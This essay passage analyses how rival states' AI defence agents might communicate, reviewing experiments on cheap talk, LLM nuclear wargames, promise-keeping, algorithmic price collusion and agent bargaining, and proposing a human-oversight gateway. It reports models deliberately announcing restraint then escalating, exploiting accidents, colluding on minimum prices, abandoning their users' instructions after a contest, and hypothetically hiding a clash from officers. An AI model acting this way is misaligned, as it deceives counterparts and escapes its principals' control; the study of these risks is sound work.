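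Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's objection but suspected that talk would help people in a stag hunt anyway. Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played in pairs, and one member of each pair could send the other a written note stating his or her intended move. One of the three stag hunts had the same threshold of 1/7. Across the stag hunts, players made the cooperative move 35 per cent of the time without notes and 91 per cent of the time with them.

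It mattered a great deal whether senders chose their move before or after writing the note. In some sessions they had to choose first, and the receivers knew this. The table compares these sessions with the ordinary ones and with a prisoner's dilemma. The last two rows follow from the counts Charness published.

| | Stag hunt, note before move | Stag hunt, move before note | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
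| Promises to cooperate that senders kept | 94% | 57% | 10% |
| Senders who cooperated and had promised to | 99% | 99% | 78% |
| Senders who did not cooperate but had promised to | 63% | 66% | 79% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise carried no information, because people who cooperated and people who didn't were equally likely to make it. In the stag hunt, about two-thirds of the senders who failed to cooperate had lied, whether they wrote the note before or after choosing their move. But 9 per cent of senders failed to cooperate when they wrote the note first, compared with 53 per cent when they chose their move first. The promise seems to have worked mainly by changing what senders went on to do. Senders who expected the other player to believe their promise had a reason to keep it.

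A message may therefore do more good before an agent commits itself than after. A's agent should send its notice before the first probe if it can, since a notice that arrives with the scan explains a decision already made. On the strictest statistical test, sessions in which the move came before the note did not differ from those without notes. But students playing for about $10 are a poor guide to how states would behave with a power grid at stake, and results from people may not apply to AI agents.

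### Models that announce one move and make another

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London used simulated nuclear crises to test whether language models keep their word when much more is supposedly at stake. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced a move and then privately chose one, which could differ. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a score that the models couldn't see. An announcement counted as honest if the announced move's score was within 50 points of the actual move's score.

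By this measure, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time: 75 per cent for GPT-5.2, 72 for Claude and 50 for Gemini. Claude was honest in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but 70 per cent of its middle-level moves and 60 per cent of its high-level moves were more aggressive than it had announced. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes Claude's private reasoning before one such move. Claude wrote that its rival would probably "expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and that the attack would exploit this mistake.

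The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between Claude's behaviour at low and high stakes, because scores are close together at the bottom of the ladder and far apart at the top. A model would pass as honest if it announced a formal protest and then sent troops over the border, since those moves are only 47 points apart, but not if it announced a nuclear threat and went one step further, to a battlefield nuclear strike. Grouping moves by the severity of the action taken also tends to select those that went further than announced. Still, the quoted reasoning shows that Claude sometimes deliberately exploited its record.

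According to the detailed description of the procedure, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved. The announcements could therefore show how honest a side had been in the past, but could not warn its rival of a coming move. The simulation tests whether models do what they announce, but it provides little evidence on whether a timely message would have calmed a rival.

### Accidents that nobody explained

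On some turns, a model could tell its rival that a harmful act was a mistake, which is the message that supporters of a channel care about most. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the mildest of which is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would make the move one to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move learned that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

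The prompts invited the models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none explicitly did. Some looked for ways to benefit from the accident instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that its own accident had opened "a 'madman' window", because its rival might now believe that it would escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the rival might take both as parts of one plan. Rivals tended to see accidents as evidence of their opponent's character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having "a consistent escalation bias".

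The rules gave the models a reason to stay silent. The side that made the more severe move gained territory, so an accident usually brought an advantage, and apologizing might have lost that advantage. The rival also couldn't have checked the explanation. In the running example, A gains nothing from a mistaken strike that makes B's agent cut off a hospital, so A's agent would have more reason to explain itself.

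Still, the result gives reason to doubt that agents will clear up misunderstandings once they have a link. The models could have given their rivals a true explanation that the rivals lacked, but didn't. A and B could avoid relying on the agents' judgement here by having a conventional program compare each agent's orders with its machines' actions and automatically send "this was a fault" whenever the two differed. This would cover mechanical accidents like those in the simulation, but not a scan that A's agent ordered on purpose and B's agent misread.

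### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

In nine games the crisis had no set deadline, and in twelve it had to end by a set turn. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. The median score of its most extreme move in a game was 175 without a deadline (moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward) and 900 with one (between a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning before doing so).

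One game was due to end on turn 20. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had announced those strikes honestly, but Gemini couldn't see the announcement in time. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. A past record can therefore mislead an opponent even when the latest message is true.

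*AI Arms and Influence* acknowledges that its deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios themselves. In one scenario with a deadline, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The sample is also small. But every agent in a fast incident is short of time, and an agent that stayed calm through months of routine contact may behave differently when it has seconds to save a network.

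### Whether the orders or the training are to blame

Critics disagree about what made the models so aggressive. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. They also avoided war after Red received new battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons against each other only when the designers ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

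League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals, rather than the models' character, may drive the escalation. They were responding partly to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text, which they say contains a lot about coercion and nuclear strategy and relatively little about calming a crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't settle the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which may have affected the results.

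The results of the earlier simulation suggest that neither explanation is enough by itself. In one scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond talk of using nuclear weapons, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against major cities within 16 turns. The goals were the same, so the choice of model clearly mattered. But GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline, though its training had not changed.

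B can study the model A uses more easily than the orders A gives its agent. If anyone can buy the model, B can run thousands of tests on a copy and measure how often it does what it says it will do. But B still doesn't know what goal A has given its agent. An agent told to keep the ministry's network running may use the same model, and send the same first message, as an agent told to win control of B's grid.

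### Rivals that run different models

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much promise-keeping depends on the situation. Groups of five agents played six games over ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own outcome, which probably encouraged deceit. The table shows how often agents went against their announcements in four of the games when all five used the same model.

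| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link: the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Tragedy of the Commons: the lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| El Farol Bar: going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 98.6% |
| Diner's Dilemma: everyone splits the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |

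The rates run from 0 to 98.6 per cent. All three models made fairly honest announcements in Weakest Link, a game in which everyone gains most if all make a full effort, as the theory would predict. But a model's honesty in one game was a poor predictor of its honesty in another. Llama was the most honest of the three in the fishing game and almost never kept its word in the bar game. A certificate that a model "keeps 95 per cent of its promises" would therefore mean little unless the test closely resembled a clash between two networks.

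An agent can break its word without being hostile. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off. Farrell and Rabin point out that a speaker who always says the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one, if the listener knows the speaker does this. The Claude agents broke their word in the first round, then mostly learned to announce the expensive dish and order it, so they became more honest but no more cooperative. In a clash, if A's agent were honest in this way, B's agent would get a warning before A's strike, but the strike would still happen.

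Problems appeared when different models played together. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 while each of them earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish in response, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as non-binding. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did worse when it received every announcement before making its own, perhaps because it then relied on more false promises.

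The make-up of the group also affects this result. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents came out ahead, so Llama is not simply gullible. More importantly for A and B, two models can read the same sentence differently and may not correct the difference as they gain experience. Rival states are likely to use different models. If A's agent treats "we will hold" as a forecast and B's agent treats it as a promise, B will see a change of plan by A as treachery.

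A fixed list of messages with agreed meanings should reduce this problem. The list could define "we are holding" as "we will take no action against your machines for the next 60 seconds", and a conventional program could enforce that meaning on each side. Shi and colleagues leave to future work whether explicit instructions about what announcements mean would remove the mismatch.

### Messages that an attacker would not send

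Rivals can make a channel more credible by choosing messages that the sender would want believed only if they were true. For example, A's agent could send "our scanner is out of control; please block it". If A were planning an attack through that scanner, it would not want B's agent to block it. B's agent can therefore believe the message without trusting A, and it loses little by blocking the scanner. An attacker might still send the request to draw attention away from another route, so B's agent should keep watching the rest of the network.

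By the same test, "this is a harmless search" is one of the least credible messages on the list, but it is the one A's agent most needs to send. The agent could ask to be blocked instead, but that would end the scan without letting A find its intruder. A would often have to choose between a message that B's agent can safely believe and one that lets A keep searching.

### What a good record is worth

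Agents could also track how often each rival's past messages proved true. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game where 20 agents, all running GPT-5 mini, shared a limited natural environment and could attack their neighbours. In some versions the agents could declare whom they planned to attack, and in some of those they could also see how truthful their neighbours had been.

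With declarations, the share of games in which the environment collapsed and everyone lost fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but the average number of attacks rose from 303 to 334 per game. Among the games with declarations, adding the truthfulness records cut the share of collapses from 13 per cent to zero and barely changed the amount of fighting. At least in this game, reliable information about rivals helped agents avoid a shared disaster without making them less aggressive towards one another. The figures may not carry over to other settings, because the experiment deceived the agents about how the environment worked.

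Claude's behaviour in the nuclear crises shows how a rival can exploit such a score. Suppose B's agent has sent A's agent 500 accurate notices about routine maintenance. An honest agent would have sent them all, but so would an agent that planned to lie once, when lying would help B most, so the notices don't help A's agent tell the two apart. It would learn more from a few cases in which B's agent told a truth that hurt B, such as admitting a fault that A would not otherwise have noticed. A could keep separate scores for truths that hurt B and truths that don't, and give the routine notices almost no weight when deciding whether to hold.

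### Backing a message with an action

Economists have long studied signals that are credible because sending them requires a sacrifice. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, for example, if less able workers would find it too hard to earn. In the stag hunt, an agent bent on striking gets 3 instead of 0 if it persuades its rival to hold. A peaceful agent gains 4, because both sides then hold instead of striking each other. A gesture that lowered its sender's payoff by 3.5 would therefore be convincing, since only a peaceful agent would still come out ahead. But it would use up nearly all the benefit of peace.

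Even this fails if striking a rival that holds is worth 5, because the attacker would then pay up to 5 for its rival's trust, while the peaceful agent would pay only 4. An agent can't prove good intentions by wasting money when an attacker would gain more from being trusted than a peaceful agent would.

A better gesture hinders an attacker more than it hinders a peaceful agent. A's agent could limit its scan to ten machines a second and leave the most sensitive part of the grid until last. This would be a nuisance for an agent looking for an intruder, but it would give B's agent time to stop an attack. B's agent could also check the speed and order of the probes for itself. Similarly, if B's agent cut one link out of twenty and announced that it would go no further for 30 seconds, A's agent could see that it still had the other nineteen. These gestures work only if the rival can see everything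 relevant. A slow scan in one part of the network proves little if A's agent could be attacking quickly in another part that B's agent can't see.

### Checks by a third party

A neutral party could check a claim that neither rival wants to prove to the other directly. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can ask each side what it knows and promise to reveal part of its answer only if the other side's answer meets some condition. They think many conversations fail because each side wants to keep secrets that it would be willing to share if it knew what the other side knew.

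A and B could each give a neutral server a list of the technical traces they have found, such as file names and account names, and the server could report only those on both lists. Unlike a direct exchange, this would not show either side everything the other had detected. Cryptographers have also developed methods that let two parties find the matches without showing their full lists to anyone. A match would be good evidence that A had found an intruder, provided B's list was honest. If B had planted the intruder's software, B would leave those traces off its list.

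A computer with a suitable security chip can produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so B's agent could verify within a second that A's defence system was running an approved version with its scanner locked. But the statement covers only that computer, and A might have a thousand others. It is therefore much better evidence that a particular scanner has stopped than that A is not attacking B.

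### Promises with a penalty

An enforceable commitment changes the sender's incentives, so the receiver has less need to judge whether the sender is honest. With a payoff of 5 for striking a rival that holds, a penalty of 2 restored the stag hunt, assuming the penalty always applied. If investigators could identify the attacker only one time in four, the penalty would have to be 8 to have the same average effect. It would also have to be enforceable even when the evidence was disputed.

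A may also lose its deposit by mistake if an intruder attacks B from one of A's machines, even if A tried to prevent the attack. A larger penalty would deter A's agent more strongly but would also give an outsider more reason to frame A. The two sides could reduce this risk by limiting the penalty to actions that carried A's signature, but then A could avoid the penalty by leaving its attacks unsigned.

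Companies could manage these problems with a contract, a deposit at a bank and an arbitrator to decide who broke the terms. States have no such arbitrator unless they agree to create one, and either could refuse to pay if the arbitrator ruled against it. A state that expected lasting control of its rival's grid might also decide that the attack was worth losing the deposit.

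## Whether the agents would settle at their principals' expense

Even if A's and B's agents can talk securely, tell the truth, believe each other and keep their promises, someone could still lose from their deal. Both states may gain while outsiders lose, as customers do when shops fix prices. One state may get poor terms because its agent bargains badly. Or the agents may agree only by abandoning their principals' instructions.

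### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Economists have studied deals at outsiders' expense for decades, and pricing software lets them study cases in which the rivals never talk. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that each let a simple learning program set its price. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

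Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the period before. That makes 225 possible situations, and in each one the program kept a score for every price. It usually chose the price with the highest score but sometimes chose at random, less and less often as time went on. After each period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

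The number *α* sets how fast the program learns (0.15 in the main experiment), and *δ* sets how much it values the future (0.95). Because the score includes what happens next, a price cut can end up with a low score even though it wins customers immediately. High prices then last for the following reason:

1. Both programs charge a high price until one of them cuts its price and takes customers from the other.
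2. The other program has learned to answer a cut with a low price of its own.
3. Both earn less for several periods, which lowers the score of the original cut.
4. Both gradually return to the high price, and cutting no longer looks worthwhile.

To check this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, for a product that cost 1 to make, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent. Most punishments ended within five to seven periods. The program that had cut first lost an average of 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit. Programs without memory could not punish price cuts, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level.

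On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 100 is what a monopolist would earn, profits reached 85 with two programs, 64 with three and 56 with four.

Retaliation could restrain A's and B's agents in the same way. The pricing programs punished briefly and then resumed cooperating, so a single fault would not have ended the arrangement. But their behavior took between 400,000 and several million periods to stabilize, and two states cannot go through that many clashes to learn restraint.

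### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charge and what they pay for fuel. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to a competitor. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so to allow for this they used how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

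Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In places with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the average rise at roughly 15 per cent. In small markets where every station had adopted, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than in those where none had. Stations in the fully automated markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise, which looks like the punishment in the simulation.

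This is good evidence that software can weaken competition without an agreement, though it depends on guesses about which stations had adopted the software. In Sweden, where researchers knew which software each station used between 2021 and 2023, the few stations with AI pricing had slightly lower margins on average. The two results may be compatible, because so few AI stations would seldom have competed with one another, and in Germany's smallest markets the effect appeared only when all the competitors were automated.

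### Price floors by the third round

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for itself to read in later periods. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or that the competitor was also a machine.

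Fish and colleagues gave pricing agents two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One set added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The other repeated the importance of profit, and led to higher prices than the first and profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily have written either without expecting the wording to matter. The main result also held when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent, and with the much newer GPT-5.2.

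The agents sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war in their plans. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more than the first time. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them.

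Anthropic ran a pricing game both with and without a private channel for the agents to talk to one another. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had the channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would sell what. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny.

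Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than agreed minimum prices. Sellers who compete hard over similar goods also end up charging the same price, but one close to cost. Anthropic describes the silent price matching as collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were, so its game does not establish how much the private channel added. The agents were also copies of Claude, which tend to make the same choices anyway. Fish and colleagues' results are better evidence that silent agents can keep prices high.

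Closing a channel therefore probably slows coordination but does not reliably end it. A ban would do little to stop two retailers' pricing agents from coordinating, because they meet thousands of times a day and can learn from each other's moves. A's and B's agents may clash only twice a year, so without a channel they would struggle to arrange a deal against a third state, and just as much to arrange a truce.

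### Where the law draws the line

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, not high prices. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained that competitors may charge similar prices because each is pursuing its own interest. Customers who sue must point to more than similar prices, although they can rely on circumstantial evidence of an agreement.

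The hotel guests who brought the case say that casino-hotels in Atlantic City sent private data on prices and occupancy to the same pricing software. They say the software used everyone's data to recommend rates, which the hotels charged about 90 per cent of the time. A lower court dismissed the claim because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves, but the appeals court revived it in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm go forward. Less than a year earlier, another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the different rulings to whether the guests had plausibly claimed that the software combined rivals' private data.

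The guests still have to prove their case. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) notes that prosecutors in a criminal case would also have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, considered agents that coordinate with rivals' agents. He argued that "intent travels with the human decision" to contribute to and rely on a system, so executives who knowingly use an agent to do what they could not lawfully do themselves are responsible. He also described a settlement in which RealPage, whose software recommends rents, agreed to use only rental data that is at least a year old and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

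This approach works less well when nobody wanted the agents to collude. The owners in the experiment by Fish and colleagues would have asked only for long-run profit. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm does not break the law just by adopting pricing software that learns to keep prices high. In Anthropic's game, investigators could have read the messages about minimum prices, but in the silent version they would have had only a list of matching prices. A ban on channels could thus remove the evidence without stopping all of the collusion.

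Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts. This seems more promising than inspecting an agent's instructions, because the instructions that produced near-monopoly profits looked innocent.

### The client with the weaker model

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the agents haggled for a week over more than 500 items without asking the employees to approve anything. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

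In two of the other versions, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each gap was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals. The same two people traded the same broken bicycle for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

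The agents chose which deals to pursue, so some of the price gap may come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues. States would have more reason than they did to exploit a weak negotiator, so the gap between A and B could be larger.

The employees who lost did not notice. Employees rated individual deals as almost equally fair under the two models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Anthropic could measure the loss only because it had several versions of the same market. B could not rerun a clash with a better agent to find out what its own agent had given away.

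Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about the advantage of larger models. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. But Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's characteristics and how they prompted their agents affected the agents' performance. B may be able to make up some of the difference with better instructions, though probably not just by telling its agent to be tough.

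Weaker models are also easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions such as choosing a route. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

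A bad bargain can still be better than war. In Fearon's $100 example, a state gains from any division that gives it more than the $30 it could expect from war. If A's agent bargains much better than B's, it may get $65 and leave B with $35. That is $15 less than B would get from an equal split, but $5 more than it could expect from war. B could end up worse off than if it had fought, however, if A's agent persuades B's agent that B would surely lose. B's agent might then accept $10, which is $20 less than B could expect from war.

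B can prevent this by setting a minimum of $30 before any talks and enforcing it with a conventional program, which can't be persuaded to accept less. It's harder to set such a minimum for a network clash, where the value of a log or an hour's access depends on what is happening. A state with weaker models therefore has good reason to prefer a fixed list of status messages, which leaves little to bargain over. A state with stronger models may push for open bargaining and may present it as the more flexible way to keep the peace.

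### Agreement for its own sake

Negotiating agents can also agree too easily. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiated tariffs and market access for six simulated countries, and the simulation then carried out the deals and scored each country's economy. Ordinary language-model agents reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but their final economic score was only 57.1, compared with 68.8 for agents that also reviewed how their earlier deals had turned out. Some deals never took effect because their terms were invalid, and others promised goods that the exporter could not supply.

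Agreement can also suppress useful information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These agents had no conflicting interests. But if only B's agent knows that a server also carries hospital traffic, it needs to keep pressing the point after A's agent proposes terms that sound reasonable.

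A could make the problem worse by rewarding its agent mainly for ending incidents quickly, because the agent could learn that conceding is the fastest way to end them. A would do better to base the reward on how things stood a day later, including whether the other side had kept to the terms.

### A contest for the code

The clearest example of agents dropping their instructions in order to make peace is the tournaments that settled some of the Mythos 5 conflicts over the shared server. The agents compared the performance of the program in their three languages and let the winner keep it.

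One agent, working in Rust, a language designed for fast programs, suggested that everyone agree on an objective, verifiable test. In its private reasoning, it noted that Rust would probably win, called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and warned against being seen to look for a favourable measure. When Rust won, the agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

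This settlement has a lot in its favor. Only one of the three rewrites could run the service, so at least two agents would fail regardless. The fight was damaging the server for everyone. All three agents accepted a contest as a way to end it, and the result depended on working code rather than on who could lock the others out.

But speed may not have been what the users wanted. A team might choose TypeScript because its programmers already know the language, and accept a slower program. The contest also gave the losers worse odds than a fair draw, in which each agent would have won one time in three. If Rust wins a speed test nine times in ten, the other two each win about one time in twenty. Agents that checked only whether the test was objective would have missed this.

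The losing agents also gave away something that wasn't theirs. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement but normally needs the client's consent to accept it. The agents could instead have stopped the sabotage, left the program as it was and asked a person to step in, as agents in other episodes did.

Ending the sabotage was therefore a good settlement, but handing over the program permanently was a breach of duty. The breach was fairly mild because all three agents served the same principal, who at least got a working program. If B's agent lost a contest with A's, B would get nothing.

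In a fast incident, the agents have a stronger excuse to settle without asking their principals, because a hospital may lose its connection while they wait for a person. That doesn't justify settling everything. A's agent can agree to stop scanning for ten minutes if B's agent restores the links, and their principals can undo both steps later. If B's agent also gave up B's right to inspect traffic from A, it would be settling a dispute that could have waited.

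### How a truce differs from a cartel

Two armed agents that stop striking each other may behave much like two shops that stop undercutting each other. Each side holds back, watches the other and retaliates if the other breaks the pattern. But the effects on outsiders differ. Customers lose the benefits of competition when the shops stop undercutting each other, whereas patients gain nothing from a clash between A and B, and a truce keeps their hospital connected.

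This also means that developers can't simply train agents to avoid coordinating with rivals. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars pushed prices up, but a similar concern about retaliation might stop B's agent from striking. Clark and Ershov's proposed test for pricing software would flag a program that punishes undercutting, but a state may want its defence agent to punish an attack. The same model may need different rules for selling goods and for defending a network.

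Deals between A's and B's agents could still resemble a cartel. The examples below are hypothetical, and C is a third state.

| What the agents agree to do | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stop scanning and striking for ten minutes | A, B and the hospital | Perhaps nobody, if both keep guarding their own machines |
| Steer the intruder's traffic into C's network | A and B | C |
| Ignore each other's break-ins to C's network | A's and B's spies | C, which might otherwise have received a warning |
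| Record the clash as a technical fault | The agents, if an accurate report would lead to tighter limits | A's and B's officers, who don't learn what went wrong |

In the last deal, the agents would be colluding against their own principals. If training had rewarded each agent for a record without incidents, both would score better by leaving this incident out, even if neither wanted anything for itself in a human sense.

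Even an honest deal can hurt someone who took no part in it. In the trade simulation by Kong and colleagues, when a country promises one supplier a larger share of its imports, the other suppliers split the remainder in the same proportions as before. Suppose a country buys 10 per cent of its cobalt from one supplier, 60 per cent from a second and 30 per cent from a third. If it promises the first supplier 30 per cent, the others' shares fall to about 47 and 23 per cent, although neither was in the negotiation. A truce could similarly shift the attacker's attention, or the two states' own forces, towards C.

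A safety truce between rivals can be hard to tell apart from a cartel. AI companies, for example, have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow AI development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity.

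The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether the law should treat an agreement between companies to slow down together as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. Such an agreement could protect the public from a dangerous model, protect the largest companies from competition, or do both. Outsiders would have more reason to trust it if the companies named the danger, limited only the work that created it, and set a date on which the limits would end unless somebody outside the group renewed them. C could reasonably ask for the same conditions in a truce between A and B.

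## What human oversight a channel would need

An agent fast enough to end a clash in seconds could also make a concession in that time, so its principal has to decide when people will oversee it. They could approve every message before the agent sends it, watch the agent and veto its mistakes, or set its authority limit in advance and check later what it did. Military writers call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons, which select their own targets but let the operator stop them.

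### Who can act in the first seconds

In the running example, the duty officers open their first alerts just as B's agent strikes at 25 seconds, and after three minutes they still don't know who started the clash. If an officer in A had to approve a message explaining the scan, the message would go out only after the hospital had lost its connection. A could keep an officer at the screen all night to approve messages faster, but in the first few seconds that officer would know only what the agent reported and could do little except agree with it.

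Approval works better one step earlier, before A's agent starts the scan, and A could require an officer to give it. The delay might let the intruder spread, but A would at least be choosing between two risks it understands. B has no such choice, because its agent has to respond to a scan that is already under way.

An officer could veto a message before or after the agent sends it. If the agent holds each message for 30 seconds to give the officer time to object, the message arrives too late. If the agent sends it at once, the officer can still withdraw a promise, but B will already know any facts the message contained. A veto is therefore useful mainly for promises that last longer than a few minutes.

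In the first seconds, the only practical form of oversight is limits set in advance. The people who write them can take months and consult lawyers and grid engineers, but they can't foresee every incident, so the limits should be narrow enough that a mistake does little harm. From about the third minute, an officer can use a veto, and by the time the two governments talk, human approval is practical again.

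### One design in full

Suppose A and B sign an agreement in peacetime and each installs a gateway, a conventional program that sits between its agent and the link. An agent can ask its gateway to send one of the listed messages, and the gateway refuses anything else. Two rules apply at all times:

- No message can make an agent lower its own defences. A message can only give it a reason not to act against the other side's machines.
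- Once both agents have paused, neither can act against the other side's machines again until a person on its own side restores that power.

The agreement then sets limits for each type of message.

| Message | Who may authorise it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a fault or a search | The agent; the gateway can also report a fault by itself | 60 seconds | Expiry, or actions that contradict the notice |
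| Request to pause | The agent | 5 seconds, or 60 once the other agent confirms | Expiry, a breach, or the start of a truce |
| Temporary truce | Both agents, but only on terms that both governments have already signed | 10 minutes, with up to three renewals by the duty officers | Expiry, one minute's notice from either duty officer, or a serious breach |
| Lasting concession | A minister, or an official with written powers; never the agent | As long as the signed agreement provides | The terms of that agreement |

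During a pause or a truce, the agents stop scanning and striking each other's machines but keep guarding their own. A truce also binds the officers, who must give the minute's notice before restoring their agent's power to strike, unless the other side has seriously breached the truce.

The timeline suggests that a truce should last ten minutes. If it begins 6 seconds into the incident, it runs out just after the ten-minute mark, by which time the officers in the running example had pieced together the sequence of events. Two renewals would extend it past the first call between the governments, at 25 minutes, and with a third it would last until just after 40 minutes. The two officers can renew without speaking to each other, but both must agree. If either refuses or doesn't answer, the truce ends.

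When a truce ends, its promises end too, but the agents do not regain their power to strike. Otherwise the clash could restart just because an officer was asleep. The drawback is that B's links may stay cut longer than necessary, because only an officer can decide to restore them.

### An incident, with and without cheating

If both sides are honest, the incident might go like this:

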